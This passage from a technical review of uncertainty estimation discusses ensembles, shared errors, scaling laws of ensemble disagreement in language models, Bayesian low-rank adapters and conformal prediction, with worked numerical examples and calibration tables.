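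None of these studies included the ensemble Kalman sampler, but its last-layer form would have the same limit because its particles share one set of features. It could lower the confidence on a cloudy image only if the cloud moved the features in a direction where the particles disagree. Letting the model skip its least certain images would not solve the problem either. Under heavy cloud, removing the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence hardly improved the accuracy of the rest, because many of the errors were confident predictions. Lehmann and colleagues suggest looking for changes in the features themselves, as density methods such as DDU do. That should work best for encoders whose features move when the image changes, but the most overconfident encoders in their study were often those whose features moved least.

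## Larger models and what disagreement between networks misses

The members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes, both near the training data and far from it. Any estimate of epistemic uncertainty based on their disagreement will then be low. Posterior samples also have this weakness because they all share the same architecture, prior and training set.

### Errors that every network shares

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) turned this into a general objection in a position paper, *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. In their main example, a simulation, networks predict a number from a single input $x$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.4, the true curve swings up and down more than seven times and the data contain almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the noise is strong. A good measure should report mostly epistemic uncertainty below 0.4 and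 mostly aleatoric uncertainty above it.

They trained a deep ensemble of ten networks, each of which outputs a mean and a variance $v$. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the spread of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. On the left, regularization kept the networks from following the swings, and they all missed the curve in much the same way. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty was therefore high where there was hardly any noise, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty was low where the predictions were worst.

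The training loss explains this. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ and a network's mean is off by $b$, the expected log loss is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{1}{2}\log v + \frac{\sigma^2 + b^2}{2v},$$

which is lowest at $v = \sigma^2 + b^2$. The network therefore adds its own squared error to the noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and all ten networks miss by 0.5 in the same direction. Each reports a variance of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, and the spread of the means is 0. The total is honest, because the errors really are about that large. The split is wrong, because 96% of the reported noise would disappear with a better-fitting network. This does little harm to someone who only needs an interval, but someone using the split to decide where to collect more data would skip the region that needs it most.

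Jiménez and colleagues also argue that deep ensembles miss part of the variation in the predictions themselves. A prediction depends on the dataset $D$ and on the random choices in training $\gamma$, such as the starting weights, and its variance is the sum of two terms:

$$\text{Var}(\hat y) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\text{Var}_\gamma(\hat y)\bigr]}_{\text{random choices in training}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat y]\bigr)}_{\text{choice of dataset}}$$

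All members of a deep ensemble train on the same data, so their spread reflects only random choices in training. If a coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses, every fully trained member outputs 0.7 and the spread is 0. But if the true rate is 0.7, estimates from new sets of ten tosses would have a standard deviation of 0.14. To measure the full variance in their simulation, Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each. Every method they tested underestimated this variance, including deep ensembles and bootstrap ensembles, whose members each train on a resampled version of the data.

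Bayesians can answer that an accurate posterior includes uncertainty about the data, even though it uses only one dataset. With a uniform prior, for example, the posterior for the coin after 7 heads in 10 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.13, close to the 0.14 from fresh tosses. Jiménez and colleagues reply that practical approximations often cover only one region of the posterior or depend on simplifying assumptions. Sommer and Rügamer want to replace these approximations with sampling for this reason.

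Neither reply deals with shared bias, since even an exact posterior can concentrate on a wrong function if its prior does not fit the task. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, defends mutual information only as a measure of how much further data would reduce the uncertainty of the prediction. He thinks this requires only that training responds to new data in an approximately Bayesian way. Under that definition, a mistake that more data would not correct is not epistemic uncertainty, whereas Jiménez and colleagues count it because a better model would remove it. The disagreement is partly about definitions, and either way it remains sound to follow the position paper's advice to treat the spread as a lower bound on the networks' uncertainty and to look for bias with held-out data.

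### Why disagreement shrinks in larger networks

Kirsch found that disagreement also depends on model size. His explanation starts with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose each trained network is certain about the one-sided coin, and half the networks say heads and half say tails. The mutual information for ten such networks is about 1 bit. Now replace each network with the average of 100 networks. Almost every average lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the mutual information falls below 0.01 bits. Someone who sees only the averages would conclude that the coin is fair. The individual networks still disagree, but almost all of that disagreement is now within the groups of 100.

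He tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. As the groups grew, they disagreed far less about photographs of house numbers, and their disagreement gradually became less useful for recognizing those photographs as unfamiliar.

Kirsch then suggests that a single large network may already work like an ensemble, because each unit in a wide layer adds up signals from many others, which is similar to averaging many smaller networks. There is some theoretical support for this, since under certain training conditions infinitely wide networks all end up computing the same function, whatever their random starting weights. Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles of small networks on handwritten digits and made the hidden layers up to 64 times wider. The mutual information fell on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while accuracy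 stayed about the same. Even so, the ensembles became slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. Fellaji and Pennerath had seen the same decline in mutual information earlier, and on CIFAR-10 it came with clearly worse detection of unfamiliar images.

Kirsch looked for hidden ensembles by training ten masks, each selecting a subset of the weights in one of the widest networks. The ten sub-networks disagreed almost as much as a fully trained ensemble of the same width. However, the training rewarded masks for differing from one another, which makes their disagreement weaker evidence of a hidden ensemble. Their combined entropy was also worse at detecting clothing than the original network's entropy. In large pretrained image classifiers, he removed the final averaging over parts of the picture and treated each part as an ensemble member, with mixed results. Kirsch says the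 experiments fit his explanation but do not prove it.

Larger networks usually make smaller errors, so they may disagree less simply because they are more accurate. Whether the decline in disagreement is a fault depends on how fast it happens compared with the decline in errors.

### Visible and invisible uncertainty in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured both. Let $E$ be the log loss of a perfect predictor of the next token, which is the part that no model can remove. If the members of an ensemble have an average loss $\bar L$ and the ensemble has a loss $L_\text{ens}$, then

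$$\underbrace{\bar L - E}_{\text{reducible loss}} = \underbrace{\bar L - L_\text{ens}}_{\text{visible}} + \underbrace{L_\text{ens} - E}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

The visible part is the loss the members recover by pooling their predictions, like the ambiguity in the earlier formula for deep ensembles. The invisible part includes every error the members share. For a well-calibrated model, the reducible loss measures the information in the preceding text that the model fails to use, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treat it as the true epistemic uncertainty. They found that recalibrating 45 public models removed less than 0.34% of the models' loss.

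The pooled prediction averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities and rescales the result to add up to 1. For example, three versions of a model with 9.7 billion weights, trained from different random starts, had an average loss of 0.446 per byte of text, and pooling lowered it to 0.435. Three members show only about two thirds of the spread of a very large ensemble, so the visible part of the loss, corrected for this, is 0.016. With $E$ set to 0.334, the reducible loss is 0.113, and about 14% of it is visible.

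The study covers 72 ensembles of public models and a family of small character-level models that the team trained. The public models were tested on web text from August 2026 to limit overlap with their training data. In some ensembles, the members differ only in their random initialization. Others pair similar models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models of about the same size. The largest pair is two DeepSeek models with 671 billion weights each, but they share their early training.

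The visible part shrinks roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$ and the invisible part roughly as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of weights, so a larger $\gamma$ or $\alpha$ means a faster decline. The last two columns show how much of each part would remain in a model with ten times as many weights.

| Model family | Invisible exponent $\alpha$ | Visible exponent $\gamma$ | Invisible part left | Visible part left |
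|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.285 | 0.200 | 52% | 63% |
| DataDecide, web text | 0.240 | 0.162 | 57% | 69% |
| DataDecide, mixed text | 0.256 | 0.152 | 55% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.276 | 0.118 | 53% | 76% |
| Delphi | 0.326 | 0.200 | 47% | 63% |
| Character-level models | 0.170 | 0.082 | 68% | 83% |

In every family, the invisible part falls faster than the visible part as models grow, so the visible share rises. In the Delphi family, it rises from 9.3% at 447 million weights to 14.4% at 9.7 billion. At a trillion weights, far beyond the measured range, the estimated share is 13% to 33%, depending on the family.

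The shares depend on $E$, whose value is unknown. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues consider values between 0.260 and 0.334 plausible. At the lower end, the Delphi share would rise only from 7.6% to 8.7%. If $E$ were 0, the share would fall with model size in all four groups of public models, but then a perfect model could predict every word of a text. The growth in the visible share is therefore fairly well supported, though the amount of growth is uncertain. The spread does not depend on $E$.

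Kirsch and Ravanbakhsh et al. both find that disagreement shrinks as models grow. Ravanbakhsh et al. add that in language models, errors shrink faster than disagreement does. Kirsch's digit networks may differ, because they became wider without becoming more accurate, so disagreement probably revealed a smaller share of their errors as they grew. The two explanations can also both be true, because Ravanbakhsh et al. trace the slow decline in disagreement to difficult tokens, on which models of all sizes keep disagreeing, and do not test whether large networks average internally.

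The same numbers support the objection of Jiménez and colleagues. Even in the Delphi ensemble with the largest members, disagreement between members misses about 86% of the estimated reducible loss.

Disagreement can still help locate errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated how far the models were from the truth at individual positions in a text by comparing them with a stronger model. In the largest ensembles of each public family, the spread explained between 27% and 54% of the variation in this distance, while the entropy of one model explained between 10% and 27%. For the character-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. Any errors that the stronger model shares with the ensemble count as correct in this test.

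The growing visible share also affects the choice between an ensemble and one larger network. If both power laws continue to hold, an ensemble will eventually beat a single model with the same total number of weights, because the gains from pooling shrink more slowly than the gains from size. At the sizes tested, most ensembles still had higher loss than the single model, though the gap was generally narrowing. On specialized data such as chess games and computer-checked mathematics, where models disagree more, some ensembles already had lower loss than the larger model.

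### Bayesian methods for part of a language model

Few groups can afford to train several large language models from scratch, or to sample all the weights of even one. Early attempts at fully Bayesian transformers also did badly. Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, found that neither variational inference nor the Laplace approximation improved on ordinary training. On a word-labeling task, the ordinary transformer had an accuracy of 97.1% and an ECE of 0.030. The Laplace approximation reached 95.9% and 0.048, and variational inference 87.1% and 0.052. On handwritten digits, the variational version was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing, which suggests that the approximation had failed. Priors with better-fitting shapes helped, but not enough. Treating the attention weights as random, instead of the network's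 own weights, gave results comparable to ordinary training. The team did not try Markov chain methods, which they considered too computationally demanding.

Later work mostly applies Bayesian methods to adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to adapt a pretrained language model to a new task. It freezes each large table of weights $W$ and adds the product of two narrow tables:

$$W_\text{new} = W + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

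The rank $r$ is the width of the narrow tables, and $a$ is a fixed scaling factor. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million weights, while $A$ and $B$ with a rank of 8 have 65,536 together. Pretrained models are fairly well calibrated, but adapting them to a small dataset often makes them overconfident. A distribution over the adapter's weights may correct this.

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the Laplace approximation has to be simplified even for an adapter, and that the usual simplification still uses a lot of memory and requires derivatives at prediction time. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead learn a distribution over two small tables per layer, from which they generate random versions of $A$ and $B$. This adds about 0.4 million weights to an adapter of 4.5 million and lengthens training by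 23%. With four samples, a prediction takes 2.8 times as long as with an ordinary adapter.

The table shows their ECE results, in percent, for Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. The first three columns are tests of commonsense and school science from the same source as the training data. For the last two, they trained the adapter on OpenBookQA and tested it on law and health exam questions. BLoB is an earlier variational method.

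| Method | WinoGrande (small) | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 30.8 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 12.8 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| Laplace approximation | 7.8 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 23.9 | 17.6 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 9.4 | 9.6 | 3.8 | 25.3 | 16.4 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, four samples | 4.9 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 16.5 | 12.9 |

The ordinary adapter is badly overconfident, and fitting a single temperature removes much of that overconfidence. The Bayesian methods often improve on this, but no method is best on every dataset. On engineering questions, the Laplace approximation has an ECE of 12.8 and Bayesian-LoRA 20.4. ECE alone can also be misleading. On WinoGrande, Bayesian-LoRA has the best ECE but a log loss of 0.79, compared with 0.68 for temperature scaling and 0.69 for giving each of the two possible answers a probability of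 one half.

Temperature scaling did less well on longer answers. When Lin and colleagues adapted a model with 14 billion weights to mathematics problems, ECE over its reasoning steps was 12.2% with ordinary training, 10.7% with temperature scaling and 5.8% with Bayesian-LoRA.

It is not clear how much of the gain comes from averaging. *C-LoRA* (2025) trains a distribution over adapter weights but can also predict with a single fixed set of weights, the distribution's mean. On some tasks, this matched or slightly beat the average of ten samples. On five of six datasets, the fixed version was better calibrated than BLoB with ten samples and a fitted temperature. Temperature scaling after sampling could make the predictions underconfident, as averaging already calibrated networks does. In one test in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), a much smaller adapter without Bayesian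 treatment lowered ECE from 0.116 to 0.065, and a distribution over its weights lowered it to 0.040. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 82.2%. These results suggest that training with a prior or with fewer free weights explains a good part of the improvement.

Adapters remain poorly calibrated on questions very different from those they were trained on. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), the newer Llama 3.1-8B, adapted to OpenBookQA with C-LoRA, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7% on similar science questions, but 26% on chemistry exams and 30% on physics exams.

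The scaling-law study offers a likely reason. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained character-level models that shared part of their training before continuing separately, and found that the share of the spread lost was about

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445},$$

where $b/T$ is the shared fraction of the training. Sharing half of the training loses about 63% of the spread, and sharing 90% loses about 82%. Pairs of adapters on one late checkpoint had two to four times less spread than pairs that continued training all their weights from that checkpoint. All the adapters share whatever the pretrained model got wrong, so averaging over them cannot reveal it.

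*Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2024) presents software that turns ordinary training into posterior sampling by adding noise to each step. According to Sommer and Rügamer's summary, its Llama 3 experiment sampled 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights with a small-batch version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text (the chance that an unfamiliar text gets a higher uncertainty score than a familiar one) rose from 0.80 with ordinary training to 0.95. But the loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. If this is an average per token, the model typically gave the correct token about 18% less probability.

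Sommer and Rügamer present these results as part of a pattern in which sampling matches or beats ordinary methods, but the English loss does not fit that pattern. The experiment supports the claim that the spread among sampled weights carries useful information, but its evidence on the quality of the averaged probabilities is unfavorable. It compared sampling only with a single network, so we can't tell whether an ensemble would have detected the unfamiliar text equally well.

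### Uncertain words and uncertain facts

These measures all concern the next token, but a user usually wants to know whether an answer is true. Duffield and colleagues name synonyms and the openings of sentences as examples of aleatoric uncertainty in language. Asked who wrote *Hamlet*, a model might begin with "William" with probability 0.4, "Shakespeare" with 0.3, "The" (as in "The author is Shakespeare") with 0.2 and "Christopher" with 0.1. The entropy of the next token is 1.85 bits. If only "Christopher" leads to a wrong answer, the entropy over the two possible answers is 0.47 bits, so most of the uncertainty is about how to phrase the answer.

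Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings with the same meaning would correct this, but a language model would still learn to predict what people write, whether or not it is true. If 70% of the texts that discuss some popular myth repeat it as fact, a perfectly calibrated model gives the myth a probability of 0.7 in that context. This correctly predicts the text and gives the lowest possible log loss. An ensemble would not help, because well-trained members would all output 0.7. In the terms of the scaling-law study, no reducible loss would be left, visible or invisible, even though the myth is false.

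Fine-tuning on questions with checked answers changes the training target, because the loss then rewards correct answers. The adapter results above are therefore more informative about whether answers are correct than next-token measurements are, at least for questions similar to those in the training data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which widened the language models' intervals in an earlier example, does not try to repair the probabilities or to separate kinds of uncertainty. For a classifier, it produces a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The standard version has four steps:

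1. Set aside $n$ labeled examples that played no part in training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct label, so that a high score means a bad surprise.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where $\delta$ is the error rate that the user accepts. Call this score $\hat q$.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score would be at most $\hat q$.

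With 99 examples and an accepted error rate of 10%, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A photograph with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a set of two labels, and a photograph with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a set of one label.

The method promises that

$$P(\text{correct label is in the set}) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

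Suppose that the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Apart from ties, the new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It has a 90% probability of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. This proof doesn't depend on the model's quality, so the guarantee holds for one network, an ensemble or a sampled posterior, and for any number of examples, although a poor model produces larger sets.

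Conformal prediction computes its scores from real outcomes, so it also accounts for errors that every network in an ensemble shares. If all members are confidently wrong on many of the held-out examples, the scores are high and the prediction sets grow, even if the spread among the members is zero. Jiménez and colleagues describe conformal prediction as complementary to estimates of epistemic uncertainty, since it does not separate ignorance from noise.

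The coverage guarantee holds on average over all inputs, not for each one. If 80% of cases are easy and their sets contain the correct label 98% of the time, overall coverage is still 90% even if the sets for the other 20% contain it only 58% of the time. Users with hard cases, who most need a reliable set, may therefore get much less than the stated coverage.

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails when the data change. In an earlier example, a network gave a logit of 4 for every photograph and was right on 88% of them until a scratched lens lowered its accuracy to 60%. Suppose it was right on 87 of 99 held-out photographs and the user accepts an error rate of 15%. The 85th smallest score then belongs to a correct prediction, so every set contains only the network's predicted label. The sets contain the correct label about 88% of the time before the scratch but 60% after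 it, which is below the guaranteed minimum of 85%.
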